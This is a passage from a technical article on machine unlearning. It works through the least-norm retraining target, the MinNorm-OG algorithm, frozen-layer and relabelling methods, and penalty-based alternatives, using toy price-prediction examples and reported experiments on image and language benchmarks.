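The two-layer network that ended up predicting zero for every basket had $A$ equal to the identity matrix and $c = (1,1)$, with a retained apple and a deleted pear at 1 euro each. Here $q = c$, so $\|q\|_2^2 = 2$. The predictor is $(1,1)$, and its piece orthogonal to the apple is $(0,1)$. Lemma 1 gives

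$$\Delta_A = -\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-\frac12\\0&-\frac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad A+\Delta_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&-\frac12\\0&\frac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output layer adds up each column, so the apple still costs $1+0 = 1$ euro and the pear now costs $-\frac12+\frac12 = 0$. The predictor has therefore changed from $e_1+e_2$ to $e_1$, where $e_i$ is the $i$th coordinate vector. The earlier failure required the output layer to shrink to zero while the first layer doubled, which cannot happen when the output layer is frozen.

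Freezing the first layer and changing only the output layer would not always work. Suppose the network has a single hidden unit that adds up the pieces of fruit, so $A = (1,1)$ and $c = 1$, which fits both receipts. If only $c$ can change, it must stay at 1 to keep the apple price correct, so the pear still costs 1 euro. Changing the first layer to $(1,0)$ removes the pear price and leaves the apple price unchanged.

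### Rebuilding the layers

The repaired network makes exactly the right predictions, but its parameters still depend on the deleted receipt. Suppose the pear had cost 3 euros, and training had ended with 3 instead of 1 in the bottom right corner of $A$. The same update would leave

$$A+\Delta_A = \begin{pmatrix}1&-\frac32\\0&\frac32\end{pmatrix}.$$

The predictions are identical to before, with the apple at 1 euro and the pear at zero, so the predictor is exact. The parameters are not exact, because anyone who can read them and knows roughly how training arranged them can recover the deleted total of 3 euros by subtracting the two numbers in the pear column.

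Theorem 4.3 deals with the case where $R$ is the norm of all the parameters. The developer first finds the right predictor by moving the first layer, then throws every layer away and builds new ones. Let $\rho = \|w\|_2$ be the norm of the new predictor, assumed nonzero, and choose any unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{L-1}$ of the right sizes. The rebuilt layers are

$$A_1 = \rho^{1/L}\,v_1\,\frac{w^\top}{\rho},\qquad A_j = \rho^{1/L}\,v_j v_{j-1}^\top,\qquad c = \rho^{1/L}\,v_{L-1}.$$

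Multiplying them together gives back $w$, since each unit vector meets itself and contributes a factor of 1.

No other network with these predictions has a smaller norm. The norm of a product of layers is at most the product of their norms, so the $L$ norms must multiply to at least $\rho$. Among positive numbers with a given product, the sum of squares is smallest when they are all equal, so the squared norm of all the parameters is at least $L\rho^{2/L}$. The rebuilt network attains this bound. The bound grows with $\rho$, so the predictor itself must also have the smallest norm of any that fits the retained data.

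For the shop, $w = (1,0)$ and $L = 2$. Choosing $v_1 = (1,0)$ gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad c = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared norm was 4 after training and 3.5 after the first-layer update, and it is now 2. If the apple cost 8 euros and the network had three layers, each rebuilt layer would have a norm of 2, and the total squared norm would be 12.

Rebuilding also removes the leak, provided the developer chooses the unit vectors without using the old layers. The rebuilt network may still not be a draw from the retraining reference, because gradient descent from ordinary random starting values generally produces different weights.

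### Nonlinear networks: moving only the last layer

A network with one hidden layer predicts

$$f(\theta,x) = \sum_j c_j\,\phi(a_j^\top x),$$

where $a_j$ holds the input weights of neuron $j$, $c_j$ is its output weight, and $\phi$ is the activation, such as ReLU. Moving the input weights is no longer safe, because a ReLU unit can switch off partway. The prediction is still linear in the output weights, though, so the developer freezes the first layer and moves only the last.

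Theorem 4.4 then gives a network that interpolates the retained set with at most $n_r$ active neurons, where $n_r$ is the number of retained records. A neuron is active if its output weight and its input weights are both nonzero.

The bound holds because each active neuron has only $n_r$ outputs on the retained data, one per record, so the outputs of any $n_r+1$ active neurons are linearly dependent. Some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, is therefore zero on every retained record. The developer can change the output weights in proportion to these coefficients, without changing any retained prediction, until one weight reaches zero and its neuron can be removed. Repeating this leaves at most $n_r$ active neurons.

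A neuron with a zero output weight contributes nothing to any prediction. In Proposition 1, the developer prunes such a neuron by setting its input weights to zero as well, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The active neurons keep the input weights they had after training.

For 50,000 retained images, the theorem allows 50,000 active neurons, so it limits their number only if the hidden layer is wider than that. It also does not guarantee the narrowest possible network. Suppose the retained receipts are for an apple at 1 euro and a pear at 1 euro. One ReLU neuron with input weights $(1,1)$ fits both. If the trained neurons have weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, an update that changes only the output layer needs both neurons, which meets the bound but is twice the minimum width. The bound is close to the best possible for the hardest datasets, which need almost as many neurons as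 records, but most retained sets are presumably easier.

### What the frozen neurons keep

Block and colleagues write that no trace of the forget set remains. Theorem 4.4 doesn't prove anything so strong, and a network with three ReLU neurons shows the gap. The shop sells apples and pears, retains a receipt for an apple at 1 euro and deletes one for an apple and a pear at 3 euros. Training on both left these weights:

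| Neuron | Input weights | Output weight | Output for the apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 1 |

The network predicts $0.5+0.5 = 1$ euro for the apple and $0.5+1+1.5 = 3$ euros for the deleted basket. With the input weights frozen, fitting the apple requires only $c_1+c_3 = 1$.

Two networks interpolate the retained set with one active neuron, the fewest possible. Output weights of $(1,0,0)$ keep the first neuron, and the prediction for the deleted basket falls to 1 euro. Output weights of $(0,0,1)$ keep the third neuron, and the prediction is 3 euros, exactly the total that the customer asked the shop to forget. Pruning does not change the third neuron's weights of $(1,2)$. Preferring small output weights would not decide between the two networks either, since the absolute values of those weights sum to 1 in both.

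The theorem guarantees the fit and limits the number of neurons. Proving that no trace of the deleted receipt remains would require showing that the surviving weights would have been the same whatever the receipt contained, which is not generally true of frozen weights trained on it. In a linear network the predictions would still be exact, but here they also depend on which neurons survive.

Experiments on larger networks point to the same weakness. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, made an image network forget one class of CIFAR-10 by retraining only its last layer. They copied the original model's scores for the other classes, set the forgotten class's score to minus infinity, and trained the last layer to match these scores. This took 6.2 seconds and was about 30 to 60 times faster than the five methods they compared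 it with. Although every layer below the last was identical to the original, the method did better than all five on a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a record was in its training data.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested such models with a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on the features that feed the last layer. After one method had relabelled the forgotten CIFAR-10 class at random, the network classified none of that class's images correctly, but a probe on its features classified 92.49% of them correctly, compared with 94.02% for the original network.

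However, a high probe score doesn't prove that a trace remains, so the fair comparison is with retrained models. In the same experiments, a network retrained without the class scored 77.35%, because features it learned from the other classes also happen to distinguish this one. On CIFAR-100, the retrained network scored 85.20% for its missing class, higher than the original network's 75.00%.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared networks' features with those of ten networks retrained on CIFAR-10 without one class, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. On the forgotten images, another retrained network had an average similarity of 0.800 to the ten, and the original network had 0.580. Updating only the last layer would leave the original network's similarity at 0.580, because it does not change the features.

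This matters even to a developer who releases only predictions if anyone trains the model again. Two networks of the form $f = cax$, one with $(c,a) = (2,2)$ and the other with $(1,4)$, both predict a price of 4 euros for an apple. A new receipt shows 5 euros, and the shop takes one gradient step on $c$ alone, with a step size of 0.1 and squared loss. The first network now predicts $2.4\times2 = 4.8$ euros, and the second $1.8\times4 = 7.2$.

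Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, give the general rule. Suppose an unlearned and a retrained model agree on a set of records, and each takes one gradient step on its last layer using one of those records. Square the resulting disagreement, divide by the squared step size and the squared gradient with respect to the prediction, and add this up over the choice of record. The total equals

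$$\|\Phi_{\text{re}}\Phi_{\text{re}}^\top - \Phi_{\text{un}}\Phi_{\text{un}}^\top\|_F^2,$$

where each row of $\Phi$ holds one record's features and the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. In the shop, the disagreement is 2.4 euros and the gradient is $-2$, so the left-hand side is $2.4^2/(0.1^2\times 2^2) = 144$. The right-hand side is $(4^2-2^2)^2$, also 144.

Frozen layers also can't learn anything new. Dolgova and colleagues construct a dataset in which every record carries an easy clue to its label and two further numbers. In the retained records, the product of those two numbers also gives the label, while in a small forget set it gives the opposite label. On the full data the two groups cancel out, so the trained model uses the easy clue and ignores the product. Retraining without the forget set, however small it was, produces a model that relies mainly on the product. A developer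 who freezes the hidden units can't reproduce that model, because in the original trained model those units give the same output for every retained record, so no choice of output weights can recover the product.

Letting the hidden units change does not solve this by itself. In the same construction, training with random labels on the forget set never reaches the balance of features that retraining produces, and gradient ascent can take almost as long as retraining to reach it.

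Still, changing the features can do more harm than leaving them alone. Dolgova and colleagues also removed 20% of the CIFAR-100 training data and used photographs of flowers to measure how much of what retrained models had learned was missing from other models. The untouched original was missing slightly less than the best of the eight unlearning methods and much less than most. A classifier trained on the original's features identified 89.71% of the flowers, compared with 90.29% for the retrained models and 75.46% for random relabelling. The measure of missing features doesn't count those that should have been removed, so it can't show whether the original still holds deleted data, but the results suggest that careless fine-tuning is worse for later use than freezing the features.

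### Exact parameters by relabelling

Freezing a layer during unlearning does no harm if training never changed that layer. *MUSO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model whose first layer has fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the output weights, which outnumber the records. The model is therefore linear in the weights it learns, and the paper proves that the model can reach the retrained parameters exactly, not just the retrained predictions.

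Their method keeps the deleted records but gives them new labels, then fine-tunes the trained model on all the data until it fits. Write $\theta_0$ for the output weights before training, $\theta^*$ for those after it, $P_r$ for projection onto the span of the retained features, and $Z_f$ for the matrix whose columns are the deleted records' features. The right labels are

$$\tilde y_f = Z_f^\top\bigl(\theta_0 + P_r(\theta^*-\theta_0)\bigr).$$

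The bracketed expression is the retrained model, because it is the fit to the retained data nearest to the starting point. The new labels are therefore the predictions the retrained model would make for the deleted records.

Suppose the three-price shop started training with apple, pear and mango prices of $(0,\,0.2,\,0.3)$. Its two receipts are 1 euro for an apple and 3 euros for an apple and a pear, so the trained prices are $(1,\,2,\,0.3)$. The second receipt is then deleted. Retraining on the first alone from the same start gives $(1,\,0.2,\,0.3)$, so the deleted basket would be 1.20 euros. The shop replaces the 3 on the deleted receipt with 1.20 and fine-tunes on both receipts. The pear price falls to 0.2 and the other prices don't change, so the model exactly matches the retrained one.

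Fine-tuning reaches the retrained model because that model fits all the relabelled data and differs from the trained model only within the span of the inputs, where gradient descent moves. Fine-tuning with any other label would not reach it. If the shop picks a label at random and writes 5 euros, the pear price goes to 4, further from 0.2 than before.

Random starting values no longer prevent exactness, as they did for the least-norm target. The unlearned model matches the retrained one for every starting point, so if the shop drew that point at random, the two models also have the same distribution, which is exact unlearning in the full sense. The developer must have stored the starting values, hold both the retained and the deleted records, and train to convergence with squared loss. The proof also requires features that stay fixed and are linearly independent across the records.

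Relabelling is unnecessary in a linear model, because computing the labels requires computing the bracketed expression, which the developer can use directly as the new parameters. It is of practical interest for networks, where the labels give the rest of the model a training target.

Yang and colleagues tested the linear case on 600 images of handwritten threes and sevens, with 5,000 random features. They measured the average squared difference per parameter from the retrained model, and compared two other relabelling methods, which use random labels or the outputs of an untrained network. When the model had to forget one digit entirely, the results were:

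| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Difference from retrained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 5.33% | 0 |
| Trained, before unlearning | 100% | 0.1027 |
| Random labels | 6.53% | 0.1037 |
| Untrained network's labels | 5.83% | 0.1039 |
| Calculated labels | 5.39% | 0.0001 |

All three methods look close to retraining in accuracy on the forget set, but the first two produce parameters slightly further from the retrained model's than those of the model that had unlearned nothing.

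For a deep network, Yang and colleagues treat all the layers below the last as the feature map. Those layers change during fine-tuning, so the method works in rounds. In each round it computes the current features, estimates the projection from a sample of the retained data (usually 20%), calculates new labels, and takes gradient steps on the relabelled data. The label formula gains a correction because the trained output weights no longer reproduce the original labels once the features change. Earlier methods applied a similar calculation to the prediction gradients of the whole network, but Yang and colleagues say those methods could typically handle only a few hundred records.

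The exactness proof does not carry over, for a more basic reason than the changing features. The ResNet-18 in Yang and colleagues' experiments has 512 features before its last layer and tens of thousands of retained images. If those images' features span all 512 dimensions, projecting onto their span changes nothing, and in the first round the formula returns the trained model's own predictions as the new labels. Yang and colleagues note that when the deleted features lie in the span of the retained ones, the retrained and trained output weights are identical. In that case the last layer alone is not overparameterised, even though the network is, so any unlearning has to happen in the layers the theorem does not cover.

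The results for deep networks are mixed. Yang and colleagues averaged the gap to retraining over four measures, which were accuracy on the retained, test and deleted images and a membership inference score. For forgetting the CIFAR-100 class of sea images, the average gap was 0.33 points, against 4.96 for the next best method. For forgetting a random 10% of the images, it was 10.85 points, against 12.95. Most of that 10.85-point gap came from the membership inference score, which was 18.32 for the unlearned model and 54.59 for the retrained one. Yang and colleagues compared parameters only in the linear model, so their evidence for deep networks is limited to outputs.

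## Running the alternating method on a nonlinear network

Freezing part of a network keeps the linearised answer exact, but the frozen weights can still hold information about the deleted data. MinNorm-OG, the practical algorithm that Block and colleagues propose, lets every parameter change. This makes the linearised constraint approximate again, so the algorithm takes a step, restores the fit to the retained data and recomputes the constraint before the next step.

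### The algorithm

The developer starts from the trained parameters and needs some retained records, but never the forget set. Each round goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of retained records, and from it a smaller sample.
2. Compute the prediction gradient of each sampled record at the current parameters $\theta$.
3. Split the parameters into a piece in the span of those gradients and a piece orthogonal to it, $\theta = \theta_\parallel + \theta_\perp$.
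4. Subtract a fraction of $\theta_\perp$. This is the shrinking step.
5. Descend the loss on the batch.

The shrinking step solves the linearised problem with the squared norm as $R$ and a drift penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_\Delta\; \|\theta+\Delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla f(\theta,x_i)^\top\Delta = 0 \;\text{ for every sampled } x_i.$$

The solution has a closed form. Any allowed drift is orthogonal to $\theta_\parallel$, so by Pythagoras the objective equals

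$$\|\theta_\parallel\|_2^2 + \|\theta_\perp+\Delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|_2^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the drift. Setting the derivative of the other two to zero gives $2(\theta_\perp+\Delta)+2\lambda\Delta = 0$, and therefore

$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\theta_\perp.$$

This drift is a multiple of $\theta_\perp$, so it satisfies the constraint. With $\lambda = 0$ the step removes the whole orthogonal piece, and a larger $\lambda$ removes less of it. Ridge regularisation shrinks $\theta_\parallel$ as well.

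When the model already fits its data, step 5 alone would never change it. The shrinking step moves the model off that fit, which creates an error for the descent to correct, and the descent generally leads to a different fit.

### Two rounds on the smallest network

We return to $f = abx$, with one retained apple at 1 euro and trained parameters $(2, 0.5)$. A full linearised step from these parameters lowered the predicted price to 22 cents. Setting $\lambda = 1$ halves the step.

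The prediction gradient for the apple is $(b,a)$, and the part of $(a,b)$ orthogonal to it is

$$\theta_\perp = \frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}\,(a,-b).$$

At $(2,0.5)$ this is $\frac{3.75}{4.25}(2,-0.5) \approx (1.7647,-0.4412)$. Subtracting half of it gives $(1.1176, 0.7206)$, which prices the apple at about 0.805 euros.

Now the shop descends the squared error in very small steps. Each step changes $a$ in proportion to $b$, and $b$ in proportion to $a$, so $a^2$ and $b^2$ change by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. After the half-step that difference is $1.2491 - 0.5192 = 0.7299$. Descent stops when $ab = 1$, and since $(a^2+b^2)^2 = (a^2-b^2)^2 + 4a^2b^2$, the squared norm there is

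$$\sqrt{0.7299^2+4} \approx 2.129.$$

In the second round, the orthogonal piece at $(1.1956, 0.8364)$ is $(0.4099, -0.2867)$. Subtracting half of it moves the parameters to $(0.9907, 0.9798)$, where $a^2-b^2$ is about 0.0214. Descent back to the curve gives a squared norm of $\sqrt{0.0214^2+4} \approx 2.0001$, close to the minimum of 2 for any fit.

| Stage | Parameters | Apple price | Squared norm |
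|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, 0.5) | 1 | 4.25 |
| First half-step | (1.1176, 0.7206) | 0.805 | 1.768 |
| Descent | (1.1956, 0.8364) | 1 | 2.129 |
| Second half-step | (0.9907, 0.9798) | 0.971 | 1.941 |
| Descent | (1.0054, 0.9947) | 1 | 2.0001 |

The developer should compare norms only after the descent, when the model fits again.

### Where the method can stop

Suppose the parameters $\hat\theta$ fit every retained record, and the shrinking step computed from all of those records is zero. Then $\hat\theta$ satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the constrained target when $R$ is the squared norm.

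By the closed form, a zero step means that the orthogonal piece of $\hat\theta$ is zero. All of $\hat\theta$ therefore lies in the span of the prediction gradients, so there are numbers $\alpha_i$ with

$$\hat\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\nabla f(\hat\theta,x_i).$$

The first-order conditions for minimising $\|\theta\|_2^2$ subject to $f(\theta,x_i)=y_i$ require that $\hat\theta$ satisfy the equations, which it does, and that there be multipliers $\mu_i$ with

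$$2\hat\theta = \sum_i \mu_i\,\nabla f(\hat\theta,x_i).$$

Choosing $\mu_i = 2\alpha_i$ satisfies this. In the shop, $(1,1)$ has the prediction gradient $(1,1)$, so $\alpha = 1$ and $\mu = 2$.

Conversely, if a fit meets these conditions, the orthogonal piece is zero. With squared loss, the loss gradient is also zero, so neither step changes the model.

But first-order conditions only guarantee that the norm has zero slope in every direction along the surface of fits. They hold at every local minimum, and even at a local maximum. For the model $f = (a+b^3)x$ with the apple at 1 euro, the fits lie on the curve $a = 1-b^3$. Along this curve, the squared norm has a local minimum of 1 at $b=0$, a local maximum of about 1.039 near $b = 0.35$, and its lowest value, about 0.871, near $b = 0.85$. The shrinking step is zero at all three points.

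If training ends on this curve at $b = 0.3$, a run with short steps goes to $(1,0)$ and stays there. If training ends at $b = 0.4$, the run goes to the smaller solution near $(0.386, 0.85)$. The starting point comes from training on all the data, including the deleted records, so those records can determine which solution the shop gets. The constrained target has a single solution here, so it would not depend on the deleted records.

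### Choosing the step length

Full steps can converge more slowly than shorter ones. With $\lambda = 0$, the first round on $abx$ overshoots the target, and descent brings the parameters to about $(0.817, 1.224)$, so $b$ is now larger than $a$. The next full step overshoots in the other direction, and after ten rounds the squared norm is still 2.040. Tenth-steps, with $\lambda = 9$, reach 2.044 in ten rounds, while half-steps needed only two rounds to reach 2.0001. In linear regression, however, one full step computed from all the retained records lands exactly on the target. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on how curved the model is, and for a real network the developer has to find it by trial.

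Block and colleagues start $\lambda$ at a chosen value and raise it during the run, so later shrinking steps are gentler. This helps the model converge, but if $\lambda$ rises too quickly, the run ends before the model has unlearned much.

In the three-price shop, unlearning should reduce the pear price from 2 euros to zero. Each shrinking step multiplies that price by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ starts at 1 and doubles after every step, the price falls to 1, 0.67, 0.53 and then 0.47 euros, but never below about 0.42 euros, however many steps are run. If $\lambda$ grows by 10% after each step, the price eventually falls below a tenth of a cent.

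### Sampling the retained records

The optimality result assumes that the shrinking step uses every retained record. In practice the step uses only a sample, so the method doesn't stay at the correct model even if it reaches it.

Suppose the shop retains receipts for an apple and a pear at 1 euro each, and wants to remove a mango price of 2 euros. If the sample contains only the apple, a half-step takes the prices from $(1,1,2)$ to $(1,0.5,1)$. Descent on both receipts then restores the pear price, giving $(1,1,1)$. If the next sample contains only the pear, the half-step gives $(0.5,1,0.5)$ and descent gives $(1,1,0.5)$. The mango price halves in every round, whichever receipt the shop samples. In a linear model, a small sample therefore doesn't slow the removal of the mango price, but it temporarily worsens the fit to the retained receipts in every round. The half-steps continue to do this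 even after the prices reach $(1,1,0)$, though raising $\lambda$ reduces the damage.

Descent can repair the fit only on data its batches cover. If the shop no longer has the pear receipt, the pear price halves along with the mango price, and descent does not restore it. This limit matters in Block and colleagues' image tests, where the method gets between 0.1% and 10% of the retained data. A network may still do well on the other retained images, since similar images have similar gradients, but the constraint does not guarantee it.

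The developer also sets how many rounds pass between shrinking steps. More descent between them gives the model more time to recover its fit, but makes the run longer. If a shrinking step starts before the model has recovered, the linearised constraint preserves the model's current wrong predictions.

### The last epochs

The published pseudocode puts the shrinking step before the descent, but the experiments run the descent first, using AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that gives each parameter its own step size. Ending a run on a shrinking step leaves the fit damaged, as at 0.971 euros in the $abx$ example, so the experiments finish with some epochs (passes through the available data) of descent alone.

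Too few final fitting steps leave error on the retained data, but too many let the model drift away from the smallest fit, since no later shrinking step corrects it. AdamW can cause this drift by itself. Suppose the retained receipt is for two apples and a pear at 3 euros in total, and both prices start at zero. Plain gradient descent moves along $(2,1)$ and ends at $(1.2, 0.6)$, the smallest fit. The loss gradient for the apple price is always twice that for the pear price, but AdamW divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient, so the two prices rise at the same rate. Ignoring AdamW's own small shrinking of the parameters, they end at $(1,1)$, where the squared norm is 2 instead of 1.8.

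### Which output to protect in a classifier

For a classifier, Block and colleagues use only the gradient of the predicted class's score instead of the prediction gradients for every class.

Constraining only the top score weakens the constraint. Suppose a retained photograph scores 5 for cat and 3 for dog. If drift keeps the cat score at 5 but raises the dog score to 6, the constraint is still satisfied, but the model now classifies the photograph as a dog. The descent step should correct this if the photograph is in its batch. A developer who sees this happen often could constrain all the scores, or just the gap between the top two, which still takes only one gradient per record. If the model already misclassifies a retained photograph, the constraint preserves the score of the wrong class.

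Classification also complicates the optimality result, because the gradient of the usual loss never reaches zero. The descent steps keep increasing the norm of the parameters while the shrinking steps reduce it, so the final parameters depend on the developer's schedule.

### What a round costs

To find $\theta_\perp$, the developer builds an orthonormal basis for the span of the sampled gradients, then subtracts from $\theta$ its projection onto that span. For $k$ gradients of $d$ parameters, this takes on the order of $dk^2$ operations. Computing the loss gradient over a batch of $n_B$ records takes at least on the order of $dn_B$ operations in an ordinary fully connected network, so Block and colleagues describe the extra computation as small when $k$ is below $\sqrt{n_B}$.

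Only some of the paper's experiments meet this condition. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the experiments sample 20, 40 or 50 records with a training batch of 3,000. All three sample sizes are within the limit, which is the square root of 3,000, or about 55. The CIFAR-10 experiment samples 20 records with a training batch of 256, so it exceeds the limit of 16. A data-poisoning test, in which a small network learns a sine curve, samples 50 records when there are only 50 retained points. The limit there is about 7, and $k^2$ is 50 times $n_B$.

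The MNIST result may also be too favourable, because the unlearning batches in the image tests are the same size as the forget-set batches and can be smaller than the training batches. With a forget set of 0.1% of 60,000 images, a batch could hold at most 60 images, and a sample of 20 would be well over the limit of about 8.

Exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily make the method slow. Image networks apply each weight at many positions, so computing their loss gradients takes more than $dn_B$ operations, and shrinking less often spreads the computation for shrinking over more descent steps. The sine network is small enough that the extra computation hardly matters. For a large model, memory may matter sooner, since storing 20 gradients for a network with 11 million parameters takes about 0.9 gigabytes.

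### Signs of failure

Retained loss normally rises after a shrinking step. In the $abx$ example, the squared error jumps to 0.038 in the first round and 0.0009 in the second, and descent removes it both times. If the peaks stay the same height, or the loss has not recovered by the next shrinking step, the steps may be too long, the sample too small, or the descent between steps too short. Comparing equal small steps forwards and backwards along the drift shows whether curvature or missing records cause the error. A larger $\lambda$ helps in either case.

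The final descent can bring back what the shrinking steps removed. In the $abx$ example, a deleted pear priced at $aq$, with $q = 0.5$, would share the weight $a$ with the apple and originally cost 1 euro. The first half-step also halves $q$, and the pear's price falls to 0.279 euros. Descent on the apple then raises $a$ from 1.118 to 1.196, which raises the pear's price to 0.299 euros even though its receipt is not in the loss. In a deep network, the retained and deleted records share most of their weights, so the rebound could be much larger.

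Block and colleagues report something similar on coloured handwritten digits. Colour alone is enough to identify the class in the retained images, so a retrained network relies on colour. The original network relied on the digit, and in some unlearning runs the network went back to doing so. To detect this, the developer can save a copy of the model before the last descent-only epochs and compare the copy's predictions on the forget set with those of the finished model and a retrained one.

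Other runs stayed near the original model. A developer can look for the cause by checking the length of $\theta_\perp$. If $\theta_\perp$ is long but the parameters barely move, $\lambda$ is too high or the run has too few shrinking steps. If its length is close to zero from the start, the trained model already meets the first-order conditions, as $(1,0)$ did, and changing $\lambda$ will not help.

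The norm can also fall without any unlearning. Suppose a model computes the price of an apple as $a/b$, with both parameters at 2. The prediction gradient is $(0.5,-0.5)$, which is orthogonal to $(2,2)$, so a half-step gives $(1,1)$, which halves the norm but leaves the predicted price unchanged. Many image networks contain normalisation layers that similarly cancel the scale of the weights before them, so a developer should look for changes in the predictions as well as the norm.

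### Tuning without a theorem

No theorem covers MinNorm-OG on deep networks, which Block and colleagues leave to future work. They prove guarantees for linear networks and for networks with one hidden layer, but each proof needs a drift penalty designed for that case. MinNorm-OG instead penalizes the drift's squared length and updates every layer, so those proofs do not apply. There is also no bound on how far the resulting model is from the retrained one, so the developer cannot calculate how much noise would certify the result.

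The settings therefore have to be found by experiment, and good settings for one model may be poor for another. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) tune several unlearning methods on validation data, which is set aside for choosing settings. They find that the methods' performance depends on the network's width and on whether the aim is to protect the privacy of deleted data or to remove a bias.

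A developer could choose the settings on a smaller network of the same design by deleting a similar kind of forget set, retraining once, and finding which settings bring the unlearned model closest to the retrained one. Those settings still need to be checked at full size, because the smaller network is narrower and may be more curved.

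## Choosing among other relaxations: penalties, projected gradients and loss constraints

MinNorm-OG shrinks the parameters while holding the retained predictions fixed. Many other methods also improve one quantity while protecting another, and Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, write them in one form:

$$\min_\theta\; U(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le 0.$$

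Here $U$ is the unlearning objective, and $C$ is usually the retained loss minus its value at the trained model, so the constraint prevents the retained loss from rising above that value. Fine-tuning uses the retained loss as $U$, and gradient ascent uses minus the forget loss, both without a constraint. NegGrad+, a common variant of gradient ascent, adds the constraint on retained loss. Another method minimises the sum of the absolute values of the parameters under the same constraint.

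That last method is close to the constrained target. If the trained model interpolates, its retained loss is zero, so any model whose retained loss is no higher must interpolate too. The problem is then the constrained target with the sum of absolute values as $R$.

### A penalty instead of a constraint

Ridge regularisation drops the constraint and adds the squared norm to the retained loss:

$$\min_\theta\; J(\theta;D_r)+\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

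Block and colleagues use ridge as a comparison method because, in linear regression, its solution approaches the least-norm fit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The same holds for a nonlinear model, provided the developer finds the global minimum and some model has zero retained loss. Let $\theta_\lambda$ be that minimum and $\theta_r^*$ the constrained target. The target has zero retained loss, and $\theta_\lambda$ does at least as well on the ridge objective, so

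$$J(\theta_\lambda;D_r)+\lambda\|\theta_\lambda\|_2^2\;\le\;\lambda\|\theta_r^*\|_2^2.$$

Both terms on the left are nonnegative, so $\theta_\lambda$ has a norm no larger than the target's and a retained loss of at most $\lambda\|\theta_r^*\|_2^2$. This bound goes to zero with $\lambda$. Any model that $\theta_\lambda$ approaches as $\lambda$ goes to zero fits the retained data with a norm no larger than the target's, so it solves the constrained problem.

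Descent from the trained model may not find the global minimum. In the model $f=(a+b^3)x$, if training ends at $(1,0)$, ridge moves to $(1/(1+\lambda),\,0)$ and returns to $(1,0)$ as $\lambda$ falls. Ridge and MinNorm-OG both miss the solution with smaller norm near $(0.386, 0.85)$ when they start from $(1,0)$.

Gradient descent is also slow when the penalty is small. Take the three-price shop with trained prices $(1,2,0)$ and one retained receipt, for an apple at 1 euro. For any positive $\lambda$, the ridge solution has a pear price of zero and an apple price of $1/(1+\lambda)$, but each gradient descent step of size 0.1 multiplies the pear price by $1-0.2\lambda$.

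| Penalty $\lambda$ | Final error on the apple | Steps until the pear costs less than 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 cents | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 1 cent | about 2,600 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 cents | about 26,500 |

MinNorm-OG's half-steps need only eight rounds because the projection doesn't change the apple price, so the steps can be large. A developer using ridge can start with a large penalty and lower it later, but the penalty has to stay large long enough to remove the pear price. Slow shrinking may be why ridge often stayed near the original model in Block and colleagues' experiments.

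### Setting a level of forgetting

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, put the constraint on the forget set. The developer chooses a threshold $\alpha$ and solves

$$\min_\theta\; J(\theta;D_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\theta;D_f)\ge\alpha.$$

The usual way to handle such a constraint is to add a penalty for violating it. If $c=\alpha-J(\theta;D_f)$ is the shortfall, the objective to minimise is $J(\theta;D_r)+\nu c$, where the multiplier $\nu\ge0$ sets the penalty per unit of shortfall. A fixed $\nu$ is hard to choose, since too small a value leaves the model short of the threshold and too large a value pushes it far past.

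The augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the price during the run. It adds a term $\frac{\mu}{2}c^2$ to the objective, so that the gradient becomes

$$\nabla J(\theta;D_r)-(\nu+\mu c)\,\nabla J(\theta;D_f),$$

and then uses the bracket, or zero if the bracket is negative, as the next value of $\nu$. Suppose $\alpha=4$, $\mu=0.5$ and $\nu$ starts at zero. With a forget loss of 1, the shortfall is 3 and the price rises to 1.5. If the forget loss then reaches 5, the shortfall is $-1$ and the price falls to 1. After two more rounds at 5 the price is zero, and the developer simply trains on the retained data until the forget loss drops below 4 again.

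As a refinement, Choi and colleagues measure the retained loss at the nearby parameters where it is highest and the forget loss at the nearby parameters where it is lowest, so that small later changes are less likely to undo either result. They also keep separate optimiser statistics for the two losses.

Their main experiment made a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget 1% of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. Where possible, they tuned each method until the model's answers on the forget set had a word overlap of about 0.03 or less with the correct answers. They then compared how well the models still answered questions about the other fictitious authors, real authors and world facts. A GPT model judged these answers.

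| Model | Overlap on the forget set | Combined score on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.87 | 81.9 |
| SAUL | 0.02 | 72.8 |
| SAUL without the nearby-parameter step | 0.01 | 66.0 |
| SAUL without the adjustable price | 0.01 | 57.3 |
| Next best method to reach the level | 0.01 | 67.1 |

Removing the adjustable penalty weight hurt SAUL's performance most, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from stopping in time. The next best method was an older one to which Choi and colleagues had added the adjustable weight. Without it, that method scored 62.6.

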